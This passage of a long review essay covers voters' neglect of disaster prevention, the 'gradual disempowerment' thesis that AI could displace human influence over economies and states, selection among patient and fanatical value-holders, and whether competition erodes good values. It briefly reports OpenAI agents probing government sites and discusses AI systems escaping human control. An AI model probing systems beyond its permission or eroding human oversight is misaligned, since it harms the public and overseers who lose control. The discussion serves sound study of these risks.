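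Who received the money did matter. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but did not noticeably reward relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. This looks rather like the fishery, since a farmer keeps his whole cheque but shares a levee with everybody behind it. Direct payments made up only 0.4% of preparedness spending, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that went directly to them.

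Voters may also have better reasons than the title implies. In a survey experiment by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino (2022), summarised in PoliSciData's *Survey experiment reveals*, Americans' judgements of disaster relief reflected their views about fairness. A voter who supports relief because she thinks victims deserve help is not simply selling her vote. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023), a theoretical article, examines what voting patterns can reveal about whether voters are rational. A voter might sensibly ignore preparedness because she can't tell a useful levee from a favour to a contractor, while she can easily see whether help arrived after a flood. The president would still gain no votes by building the levee.

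Disaster relief does not always win votes, and voters sometimes pay for prevention. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the federal government sent more than $94 billion to the Gulf Coast, yet the president's party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Support was even higher in Los Angeles, which most of the work would not protect. But concern about flooding may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked somewhat different questions, but that can hardly explain the whole drop.

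### Replacing people one job at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state through many separate decisions to use AI, even if no AI ever seizes power. These institutions serve people fairly well at present, they say, partly because people control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending, so companies make things that people want.

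States also need workers to tax and soldiers to defend them, and they depend on most citizens obeying the law without force. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse orders to shoot. Rulers have often provided schools and political rights because they needed educated workers and loyal armies.

Suppose AI systems become better and cheaper than people at almost every job. A company that replaces its clerks saves money, and one that keeps them may lose customers to competitors. A ministry that automates its offices gives faster service. Each decision seems reasonable, but as they accumulate, wages fall, governments get most of their tax revenue from AI businesses, and machines do more of the policing. People can still vote, but governments have much less reason to care whether they are healthy, educated or content.

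As with the Ithaca train, the price leaves out something valuable. A clerk's wage pays for her work, but not for the tiny amount she adds to the bargaining power of everyone whose work the state and the economy need. The company that replaces her saves the wage and has no reason to count that loss, which is too small to notice until millions of others have been replaced too.

Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment, and AI systems may be better at supplying them. Institutions also influence one another, so companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby governments and sway public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people remain rich but decide little, and a worse one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. They believe the worse outcome could end in extinction.

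*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar argument about culture. Harmful ideologies have needed human followers, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. An ideology that AI systems could spread among themselves would not have that limit. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, singles this out as a great point.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict and organised resistance. He says they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. For example, customers who fear that a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing influence could therefore set off a political upheaval long before AI had replaced most workers.

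This is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect the growing wealth of AI businesses to make regulation harder, and AI surveillance to let governments stop protests before they spread. A general strike is a serious threat while companies still need workers, but hardly one afterwards. Better information might not be enough either, because even if every fishing family had a wise and loyal AI adviser, each adviser could correctly tell its family to set a third net.

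Another hope is that people could live on shares or a public income instead of wages. A public income would make them depend on a state that no longer needed them. Shares would give them money, but owners have not always kept their power. Kulveit and his co-authors cite a comparison with England's landed aristocracy, who started from a strong position but lost influence to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

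The best existing evidence on this point comes from countries that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states. Their governments need little tax from citizens, can buy the loyalty of important groups, and tend to be less answerable to the public. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not a fair description of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where oil has made citizens fairly well off but they have little say in government. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and has remained democratic, though it had strong democratic institutions before it found any.

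The paper recommends that governments pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. But if the tax became a main source of revenue, governments would depend more on AI and less on workers. The tax's success would then depend on laws and habits that kept governments answerable to citizens for some other reason, as perhaps in Norway.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the argument's assumption that institutions now serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the rest of the argument needs another look. In a country where most people already have little influence, AI has less to take away. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* argues that even very able researchers accept the point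 about jobs and then avoid its implications for states and culture. That may be true of some critics, but it does not provide the scenarios or empirical claims the commenter wanted.

Some newer work looks for early signs in how people use AI now. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines when relying on an AI system may leave someone with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. It notes that deferring to an AI system is not harmful in itself. But if teams that defer to AI worked faster than people who think for themselves, they could win more and more of the important work, and the values behind that work would change. This is a possible link between individual habits and the larger scenario, but confirming it would require evidence that such teams do win more of the work.

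*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) combines the argument with the neglect of prevention. Sahoo imagines that after the arrival of AGI, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people, AI systems direct attention and money to the most visible crisis, the staff who worked on long-term problems leave, and officials gradually lose the ability to question the systems' recommendations. In his simulations, this loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards.

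These figures are speculative, because Sahoo chose the equations and assumptions behind them for a society that does not yet exist, and he does not test them against the record of any real government. California's flood vote is also some evidence against the idea that neglect must lead to more neglect. The state had put off levee work despite repeated warnings, but its voters still changed course after Katrina.

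Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring how many important decisions people still make, requiring human oversight of some of them, taxing AI revenue and strengthening democratic procedures. Limits on AI would sacrifice some of its benefits, so companies would have a reason to evade the limits. A country that adopted strict limits alone could fall behind the others and still not prevent disempowerment.

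## Whether patient people come to shape the future

If people who care about later centuries keep gaining wealth and followers, the distant future could mostly reflect long-term aims, even though few people hold them now. This would be an example of selection, in which holders of some aims gain numbers, wealth or power faster than holders of others. Christiano expects altruists to gain influence without special help, based on an argument of this kind.

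### Why patience should win

Christiano's first premise is that anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive and gather resources, whatever they value. Suppose a woman wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. She would be foolish to spend everything on making people happy today while he takes all the land. She has as much reason as he does to acquire and defend resources, or to join with others to stop him from expanding. Among people who plan this well, selection would not favour the selfish over the altruistic.

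The second premise is that people who care most about later times invest most in them. Someone who cares about the year 2300 will save money that her neighbour would spend. She may also have more children, or use her political influence to shape the next century's government rather than to win the next election. Over many generations, a growing share of the world's wealth and institutions will come from people like her. Christiano concludes that people's wishes about their own lives will eventually have little influence compared with wishes about society's very long-run future.

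His argument for a good future also depends on long-term aims being mostly decent. He thinks these aims resemble the moral views people profess, and that people would largely agree on them after reflection. But he bases this mainly on academics and intellectuals, who he admits may not be typical.

Patient creatures don't run the world, though billions of years of competition might have been expected to favour them. One of the two reasons Christiano gives is that animals, including people, rarely work backwards from a distant goal. They act on short-range drives such as hunger and fear, and evolution could favour the drives that led to survival and offspring without producing any concern for the far future. Similarly, a firm whose managers enjoy growth for its own sake expands more easily than a charity that would have to grow for the sake of its mission.

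The other reason is that each generation copies the last one's values badly. Parents cannot choose what their children will care about. The founder of a charitable foundation has to hire staff from the general population, and they gradually pull the foundation back towards what most people want. This is value drift, an unplanned change in what a person, organisation or society cares about. Christiano expects both obstacles to weaken if people build machines or organisations that can plan far ahead and pass on their values accurately.

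### Three hundred years of saving

Suppose patient investors own 1% of all wealth. They earn the same return as everyone else but spend less of it, so their wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster. At the start they own $1 for every $99 that others own. If this ratio grows by 2% a year, it will be about 380 times as large after 300 years (1.02^300). They will then own $380 for every $99 that others own, or about 80% of the total. Most of the change comes late, since their share is only 7% after one century and 35% after two.

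But patient investors die, and their heirs may not share their aim. Suppose that every 30 years, half of the patient investors' holdings pass to heirs who don't share it. Between handovers, the ratio of patient to other wealth grows by a factor of 1.81. The handover then cuts it by at least half, to about nine-tenths of what it was 30 years before. After ten handovers, the patient share has fallen from 1% to about 0.35%. At this rate of growth, the patient share will shrink whenever more than about 45% of the holdings pass to such heirs at each handover.

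Smaller losses would also limit the patient share. If patient people lost a fifth of their holdings to everyone else each time, their share would reach 24% after 300 years and eventually level off at about 55%, because the amount they lost would grow with their holdings.

Converts can offset some of this loss. Suppose half of the patient holdings are still diverted from the long-term aim, but 1% of everyone else's wealth passes to heirs who have adopted it. The patient share would then settle at about 6%. People who want to influence the distant future may therefore gain as much from teaching and persuasion as from saving.

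### When markets favour patient investors

Economists have proved that in some idealised markets, only the most patient investors remain in the end. *Asset Market Dynamics in Equilibrium Models* shows this for investors with logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their satisfaction.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, allowed investors to disagree about what would happen as well. They showed that in an efficient market, only patience and the accuracy of people's beliefs determine who survives, in the sense of not having their consumption dwindle to nothing. In a later survey, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combined the two in a survival index:

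index = log β − Σ p log(p / q)

Here β is the weight an investor gives to next year's wellbeing compared with this year's, so a patient investor has a β close to 1. For each event that might happen, p is its true probability and q is the probability she gives it. The sum over all events is zero if her beliefs are correct and grows as they become less accurate. Any investor whose index is lower than another's will eventually vanish from the market.

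Suppose half of all years are wet and half are dry, and people can buy claims that pay out in one or the other. An impatient investor with a β of 0.96 knows the odds, and his index is −0.041. A patient investor with a β of 0.98 thinks that 55% of years are wet. Her error lowers her index by 0.005, to −0.025, which is still higher than his, so he vanishes. If she thinks that 70% of years are wet, the error lowers her index by 0.087, to −0.107. Her patience no longer makes up for the error, and she vanishes instead.

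The winner need not care about the distant future. The dictionary entry *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a related result, published by Blume and Easley in 1992, that an investor who saves the largest fraction of her wealth and divides it among assets according to the true odds will end up with everything. A miser who saves out of habit would do as well as a philanthropist who saves and invests the same way in the hope of helping people in 2500.

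The entry also describes a 1999 result by Dutta and Radner. A firm that maximises the expected present value of its dividends will keep only limited reserves, so a run of losses will almost surely bankrupt it eventually. Firms that keep more have a chance of surviving for ever. This gives some support to the idea that organisations run for their owners' discounted benefit tend to disappear.

These results depend on strong assumptions, including complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every event that might matter. Blume and Easley give an example with two equally patient investors who can buy only one asset. The first correctly expects it to double in value each round. The second wrongly expects it to triple, so he saves more. If they start with equal wealth, the first investor holds less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten rounds. She would bet against his forecast,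 but no such bet is available. Real markets are also incomplete, and it is hard to know how often errors like his pay off in them.

Another assumption is that total output stays within fixed limits. In an economy that keeps growing, the outcome also depends on how quickly people's satisfaction levels off as they get richer. Someone who expects to be richer later has less reason to save if the extra wealth will mean little to her. A somewhat less patient person whose wants never level off may save more and end up with nearly all the wealth. That person could be an altruist who values the billionth happy life as much as the first, or someone who wants ever more shrines to himself.

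The investors in these models also live forever, so the proofs leave out inheritance, which ruined the patient investors in the example above.

### Why so few organisations take a long view

The economist Robin Hanson expects that, if competition continues, some organisations will eventually learn to plan over very long periods and then dominate the rest. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he describes how planning has slowly extended further into the future. Predators planned parts of a chase, and human foragers did not plan much further ahead. Farmers learned to save grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Organisations today can manage modest plans over a few years, but usually fail at anything much longer.

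He also thinks that a family, firm or nation that learns to plan further ahead gains an advantage even if nobody else does, so nobody has to wait for a general agreement. The fishing families did need an agreement, because a family that used fewer nets on its own would only have lost by it.

In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson adds that people with long-term aims have to think more about their rivals. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can make art and fall in love without working or even eating. A country that looks only two years ahead can borrow heavily and neglect its schools, but one that wants to prosper for a century has to worry about how its birth rate, savings and institutions compare with those of other countries. Hanson complains that most people who claim to take long views ignore competition, probably because they talk about the future mainly to show others what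 they value.

Hanson's own evidence suggests that few people yet take a long view. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, he points out that investment returns have long been well above economic growth. At a return of 5% and growth of 3%, a fund that reinvested everything would grow more than 300-fold relative to the economy over 300 years. A church or a family could buy a great deal of future influence this way, yet few seem to try. He also says that about 8% of world production goes into projects costing over a billion dollars each, and that these usually run late and cost more than they are worth. People who build a fortune often fail to pass on the habits that built it, so their grandchildren are poor again.

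One explanation Hanson considers is that evolution may have led parents to count a benefit to a child at half its value, and to halve it again for each later generation, because children carry only half of each parent's genes. A commenter replied that ageing explains more, since people give to their children rather than to their future selves, who will be old. Hanson also considers the possibility that people are bad at making long plans, and that somebody will steal or waste any wealth they set aside.

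Hanson leans towards thinking that cultures can learn to act for the long term but have so far done so in only a few areas. Religions and political movements do put a lot of resources into teaching the young and seeking converts in order to gain influence later. A congregation's faith is also harder for a dishonest manager to steal than the money in a trust fund. Seeking converts fits the arithmetic of inheritance rather well, because a movement that wins them can survive even if many of its members' children leave.

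It is less clear whether cultures will learn to plan better in other areas. Hanson blames poor incentives. Someone who writes a five-year plan may lose her job if it fails, but someone who writes a fifty-year plan can finish her career before anyone finds out. He suggests prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen, but acknowledges that there has been little experience with long-term ones. His evidence would also fit a gloomier view, that long-term plans fail because nobody can foresee enough to make them work. Competition would then have no successful long-term planners to favour.

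### Fanatics are patient too

Even if long views win, Hanson expects people to fight over which direction to take. Crawford examines this problem with the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how the shares of different groups in a population change:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is group i's share of the population, and dx_i/dt is how fast that share is changing. The group's propagation rate, f_i, is how quickly its members multiply, whether by having children or by winning converts, and f̄ is the average rate across the population, weighted by group size. A group's share grows if its rate is above the average and shrinks if it is below. Because x_i multiplies the difference, a tiny group gains little at first even if its rate is high.

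The equation describes some markets quite well. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, derived a version for equally patient investors with logarithmic utility, under certain assumptions about how they form beliefs. In his version, investors gain when they gave a higher than average probability to what happened. There is less reason to trust the equation for the spread of ideas from person to person. Blume and Easley suspect that economists often use it for social learning because it is familiar, and would prefer models that fit the actual social process.

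Crawford first considers only two groups, near-term people and long-term altruists. If the altruists always have the higher rate, their share will approach 100%, however few they are at the start. With a 10% advantage, his equation has altruists growing from 1% to about 2% of the population in seven steps and reaching 5% only after 16 or 17, though he says they would reach 5% within seven. That would require an advantage of about 24%. He correctly says that with a 50% advantage, the altruists would pass 10% within five steps and reach 60% in ten.

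He then adds fanatics, whose long-term plans Christiano would hate. They start at 0.2% of the population and the altruists at 1%. The rates are 1.8 for the fanatics, 1.5 for the altruists and 1 for everybody else. At first, nearly everyone is in the slowest group, so the average rate is only about 1.007 and the altruists' share grows quickly. But the average rises as the fanatics multiply. When it passes 1.5, after about eight steps, the altruists' share peaks at just over 20% and begins to shrink, although their own rate has not changed. By then the fanatics make up half the population. After 20 steps, the altruists are back to about 1%, and nearly everyone else is a fanatic.

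Crawford chose these rates as an illustration, and he admits that fanatics are unlikely to stay ahead forever, since they tend to recruit well in times of fear and badly in peaceful times. In another of his examples, the altruists start with 5% of the population and keep a steady rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups start with 9.5% each. The fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2 and have a rate of 0.8 the rest of the time. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, but each one loses more during its bad spells than it gains in its good one. If each turn lasts one step, the altruists will make up about 95% of the population after every group has had its turn.

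A great deal therefore depends on average rates over long periods, which nobody knows. Altruists may have more appealing ideas and, for now, better technology, but Crawford doubts their technological lead will last. Influence also doesn't depend only on numbers. Altruists may gain it by reasoning carefully and cooperating with others, and a small group of fanatics may gain it by seizing power and silencing critics.

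### What near-term people can do in the meantime

Crawford also doubts that long-term altruists will have more influence than people with near-term aims, even if there are no fanatics. Altruists who know how little they understand about morality or the consequences of their actions may hesitate to act drastically, while people with near-term aims may have fewer doubts. He gives the example of Donald Trump, whom he regards as mainly concerned with the short term, but whose decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects.

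This only partly answers Christiano, who could say that people with near-term aims will often change the future without getting what they want from it. But their actions can still matter more than selection, because selection is slow. In the savings example, patient investors have only 7% of the wealth after a century. By then, other people may have caused a lock-in, a state in which values or institutions are too entrenched for later people to change. Christiano accepts that a short-sighted competitor could win irreversibly, for example by killing everyone else.

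Altruists could also gain complete control and still fail. Crawford writes that if they used very powerful AI to carry out their plans, it might not adopt their values, or they might give it values they would reject after more thought. Fanatics can make mistakes too, but he thinks there are many ways for the future to go badly and few for it to go well, so a mistake is more likely to spoil an altruist's good plan than to rescue a fanatic's bad one.

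### Rivals with equal patience

Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign precise probabilities to a good future. That seems right when the question is which values will prevail, but there are better grounds for expecting patient people to gain influence. The market results support this expectation, at least where people live long enough or pass on their aims well enough for saving to pay off.

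Even if patient people come to own most of the world's wealth, most of it won't necessarily belong to altruists. By Christiano's first premise, someone who wants happy people and someone who wants copies of himself have the same reason to gather resources. If they are equally patient and skilful, their wealth will grow at the same rate. Suppose altruists own 20% of all patient wealth today and the rest belongs to people who want to glorify a nation or a family. When patient investors own 80% of everything, altruists will own 16% and the others 64%.

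Small differences in other respects can then decide the outcome, such as how accurately a movement forecasts and how well it keeps the next generation loyal. Suppose two movements start with equal wealth, save equally and win no converts, but one keeps nine-tenths of its wealth at each handover to the next generation and the other keeps eight-tenths. After ten handovers, the first will have more than three times as much as the second. A movement may keep the next generation loyal because its ideas are good, or because it punishes anyone who leaves.

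## Whether competition wears away what is good

Patience can help people gain influence, and so may a willingness to give up leisure, honesty or kindness. Suppose leisure, honesty and kindness each make people slightly worse at gaining money, land or followers. People who give one up will pull ahead, and the rest will have to copy them or fall behind. If this goes on for long enough, the winners will be people who have given up every good thing that made them less competitive.

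Any step of this argument can fail. Honesty may win more customers than it loses, or the competition may end before small disadvantages have added up. People may also be able to set something good aside while they compete and return to it once they have won.

### Efficient societies that nobody enjoys

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways in which a society could grow ever more productive while losing what made it worth having. In both, people can run human minds as computer programs. They can copy a good worker very quickly, so traits that help a mind succeed in business can spread much faster than genes ever did.

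In the first scenario, minds save money by outsourcing work to specialised programs. A mind might pay a program to do its accounts, and later to plan and make judgements for it. Programs built to standard designs may work together better than whole human minds do. Eventually the economy may consist only of such programs, none of them conscious. It would contain structures more intricate than any we know, but nobody whose life could go well or badly.

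In the second scenario, the workers may be conscious, but they do nothing except work. They have no jokes, friendships, sports or music, because a rival who spent those hours working would earn more and could afford more copies of himself.

Bostrom considered the hope that dancing, wit and art would survive competition because they are useful. On one theory, they spread among our ancestors because they displayed health and intelligence in a way that was hard to fake. But an employer who can test a program's abilities directly does not need such displays to judge it.

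The psychiatrist Scott Alexander found the same pattern in more ordinary cases, including arms races and sweatshops. His essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) takes the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, who took it from a god to whom parents were said to sacrifice their children. In one example, rats reach an empty island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Once the island is full, a group of rats that gives up art can raise more young than the others, and after some generations no artists remain.

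Alexander thought four things had limited the damage so far. Sometimes there is more than enough for everyone, as there was when the rats arrived. Bodies have limits, so a slave owner who gives slaves no food or rest soon gets no work from them. Companies and politicians have to please customers and voters to some extent. People can also agree on rules and enforce them. He feared that technology would weaken the first three, since machines need no sleep, and could either strengthen or weaken the fourth.

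His essay can make competition sound stricter than it usually is. A firm with loyal customers can waste some money and survive, and kings have often stopped conquering long before their kingdoms broke up. Even very fast growth may not last if the next generation leaves, as with the patient investors' heirs. If each couple in Quiverfull, an American Christian movement that rejects birth control, had ten children who all stayed, the movement would grow fivefold every generation. But if eight left, the remaining two would only replace their parents.

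*Moloch*, a response from a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, adds that selecting hard for one thing need not destroy everything else that people value. An election, for example, selects for winning votes, which a candidate may do by being honest or by pretending to be. The result depends largely on whether deception takes less effort than honesty and how easily voters can detect it.

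### Copying the winning strategy

In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that he thought Alexander had not distinguished clearly enough. The first is an each-we dilemma, such as an arms race or the fishing families' third nets, in which everyone would welcome an agreement that held. In the second, which Carlsmith thinks is harder, people with good values may lose simply because of what they value, even when nobody is wasting anything.

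He also distinguishes a person's work from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard's strength serves the parents' values. Similarly, people could lose every job to machines and still shape the future if the machines worked for them. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that people would keep such control for long, but Carlsmith's harder problem would remain even if they kept it.

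The main reply to that problem is the strategy-stealing assumption. Mathematicians had long used "strategy stealing" for arguments about games in which one player can adopt any plan that would work for the other. Christiano applied the idea to the long-term future in 2019. He built on his earlier point that a woman who wants happy people has the same reason to gather resources as a rival who wants to fill the world with paperclips. She can therefore copy the rival's methods, and the two need to act differently only at the end, when he makes paperclips and she makes people happy. If she starts with 1% of the world's resources, she can expect to finish with about 1% of the influence.

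This reply works best if her values reduce her wealth only once. If she gives away 5% of her wealth today and then invests exactly as he does, she will always be 5% behind. But if her values slow her growth a little every year, the gap will keep widening. If her wealth grows by 4.95% a year and his by 5%, she will have 38% less than he does after 1,000 years, because (1.0495/1.05)^1000 is about 0.62, and less than a tenth as much after 5,000 years.

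But nobody could grow at such rates for that long. At 5% a year, wealth would increase by a factor of more than a billion trillion in the first millennium, and people would run short of matter and energy well before that. If growth stopped after 400 years, she would be only 17% behind. Even after falling behind, she can still use everything she has for happy lives, as long as her property is safe.

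In 2012, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, made a similar argument about settling space. He imagined two civilisations that start near each other at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land.

Each probe needs a huge store of information for navigation and manufacturing. An instruction to create happy lives later might enlarge that store by one part in a billion. Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow a probe by only one part in a trillion, since most of its mass is fuel, machinery and shielding. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance collisions with dust or uneven distances between stars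 would matter far more.

With unlimited space, even this tiny handicap would eventually decide the race, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. But because the universe is expanding, galaxies beyond some billions of light-years are receding too fast for anyone to reach, so the race has to end. If the two civilisations then had equal shares, the result could be half as good as a universe settled by Eudaimonians alone.

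The Eudaimonians must also remember what they were racing for. Shulman thinks this would be easier for machines than for living things, because a probe can compare several copies of its instructions and correct errors. A reader of his post agreed that the plan could work but said it would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe was a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another reader pointed out that the probes might suffer on the way, or might use up most of what they had settled in defending it.

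### When good people cannot copy the winners

Carlsmith borrows the example of locusts to show how copying a competitor could fail. A paperclip maker and the Eudaimonians both want something left at the end, so both could gain by agreeing not to waste galaxies on racing faster. A locust has no such reason to hold back, and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The Eudaimonians could do the same, but they would destroy what they hoped to use.

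Shulman answers that wasteful methods bring less and less advantage as the race nears its end. Burning the last galaxies gains nothing, because there is nowhere left to go, so the Eudaimonians could save those galaxies and stop using wasteful methods well before the end. How much they would have to burn first depends on poorly understood physics and on whether they could defend what they saved, since locusts might be willing to use everything for weapons.

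Other failures on Carlsmith's list can happen with more ordinary rivals. Some people refuse to lie, cheat or steal even for a good cause, while their opponents may be willing to. The most effective methods may also do harm while people are using them. If enslaving workers were the fastest way to build an economy, someone who hated slavery could not do it for two centuries and make up for it afterwards without betraying her values.

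A society that protects frail human bodies has a weakness that a society of machines lacks. A group that doesn't care what its successors value can keep the resources that others use to prevent value drift. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. Carlsmith also shares Crawford's worry that careful people will hesitate while reckless ones act.

A critic raised another objection to Christiano's argument, that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI assistant could plan for them, but if it served only their immediate wishes, it would repeat their mistakes. Christiano answered that he meant broader wishes, such as gaining resources and staying in control of them. He still worried that people would give their resources to badly designed AI systems that had seemed a good idea at the time.

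Carlsmith admits that the comparison is a little unfair, because he can choose from all possible rivals the one most likely to beat good people. A cruel movement may have taboos or helpless members of its own. Strength also depends on circumstances, as a shark would beat a gorilla in water but not on land. Good values are probably at a disadvantage sometimes, but rivals who could exploit it may not exist.

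It is also not certain that locusts would create a world without value. They would need intelligence to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and any mind that can model itself and its surroundings may be conscious. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty. He also suspects that locusts would cooperate when it benefited them and be unkind to the weak. He concludes that unrestrained competition could turn out very badly, and that the risk is high enough to justify some limits.

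### Honest suppliers in a competitive market

On a smaller scale, economists have studied whether competition makes firms behave worse. In a 2004 article, *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Andrei Shleifer argued that it sometimes does. If one manufacturer cuts costs by employing children, prices fall and its rivals earn less. Those rivals may dislike child labour as much as before, but they can no longer afford to avoid it. Shleifer's other examples include bribery and misleading company accounts. He thought people often blame greed for conduct that competition has caused.

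Shleifer was more hopeful about the long run because competition also makes societies richer. Richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, as customers and through the laws they support.

In *The Morality of Markets* (2023), Dewatripont and Tirole challenge the first half of this story. Competition makes an ethical supplier's customers readier to leave, so acting well loses more sales. But it also lowers prices and profit margins, so each lost sale matters less compared with the supplier's conscience. Under certain conditions, these two effects cancel exactly.

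In the simplest case, a supplier chooses a price p and a level of ethical conduct a to maximise

(p − c(a) + αW(a)) × D(p + φ(a))

Here c(a) is the cost of producing one unit, W(a) is the moral worth of how the supplier produces it, and α is the weight the supplier gives to that worth. Better conduct makes the product less attractive to some customers, as if its price had risen by φ(a). D is the number of units they buy. If we write q for p + φ(a), the expression becomes

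(q − φ(a) − c(a) + αW(a)) × D(q)

For any q, the supplier does best by choosing the a that maximizes αW(a) − φ(a) − c(a). Competition changes D, but D does not affect this choice.

Suppose patients would pay $10 more to see a doctor who signs false sick notes, and one doctor would give up $15 per patient to avoid signing them. She can refuse, cut her fee by $10 and keep the same patients. Because she loses only $10 per patient, refusing is worth it to her however many rivals she has.

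The result depends on three assumptions. Suppliers must care about consequences in proportion to how much they sell, so that two tonnes of pollution trouble them twice as much as one. The cost of behaving better must also rise in proportion to output, and prices must be free to move.

The last assumption matters because competition can wear away honesty when prices are fixed. Suppose a regulator fixes the fee, leaving every doctor $40 per patient after costs. The doctor then has no way to make up for refusing to sign the notes. With 100 patients, she earns $4,000 if she signs. If she has few rivals and loses only ten patients by refusing, she earns $3,600 and values her honesty towards the other 90 at $1,350. The total is $4,950, so she refuses. If she has more rivals and loses 60 patients, she earns $1,600 and values her honesty towards the other 40 at $600. The total is only $2,200, so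 she signs.

The doctor also has to pay her bills. Suppose doctors can set their own prices again, but competition has cut the margin to $6 per patient for doctors who sign. An honest doctor who charges $10 less will lose $4 on each patient. She would gladly accept that loss for her conscience, but she will run out of money. Charities and other non-profits may have the same problem even sooner, since they aim only to cover their costs. Dewatripont and Tirole find that such suppliers end up imitating less ethical ones, and suggest protecting them from intense competition with for-profit firms instead of weakening competition everywhere.

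This exception restores much of Shleifer's argument, because the suppliers most likely to go under are the ones who would pay most to behave well. The model also keeps the number of suppliers fixed. Even if the honest doctor stays in business, she earns less than her rivals and has less money to open a second clinic. Honest doctors could therefore become rarer even if none of them became less honest.

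### AI companies that want to go slower

A similar conflict arose among AI companies in 2026. Some of their leaders and staff said that development should slow down, but the companies kept competing. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

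Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay appeared (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). The release doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere. A company can admit evaluators without losing much ground, but it may fall behind if it alone slows down. Companies do sometimes stop alone. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in new safeguards. But OpenAI was responding to dangerous behaviour by its own systems, not agreeing with rivals on a slower pace. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force.

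### Agreements, defences and a central authority

If all the companies would prefer a slower race, an agreement could help all of them. Each would need to know that the others were keeping to it, so they would have to allow inspections and accept penalties. Agreements among competitors also do harm. Guilds and monopolies have often kept out newcomers and better methods while claiming to protect standards. An agreement to avoid waste also won't attract a locust, because the waste is part of what it wants.

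Good people could instead defend what they already have and let others compete as they like. This takes fairly few resources if a defender can hold territory with much less than an attacker would need to take it. Long distances in space might give defenders that advantage. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at about 80%, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy roughly 20% of the future's value. But the most efficient structures in space might be large and easy to hit, and a weapon that let a small group destroy everything would make local defences useless. Strong defences would also protect tyrants, so nobody outside could stop a distant colony from torturing its inhabitants.

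Bostrom thought that under some conditions only a central authority could prevent the outcomes he feared. He called it a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. It could ban some kinds of competitor or change what competition rewards. In the example of 4.95% and 5% growth, a yearly tax of about 0.05% on the faster-growing party's wealth would remove its advantage. The authority would have to collect this small tax from every such party every year for as long as the competition lasted.

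The same power could suppress harmless experiments and useful rivals. Carlsmith compares it to Kronos, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. An authority might also entrench its own mistakes. Officials and factions would still fight for control within it, and the most ruthless might win. If the authority governed only part of the world, or met a rival from outside, its limits on its own people could leave them too weak to resist.

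## How much is lost when nobody aims at the best

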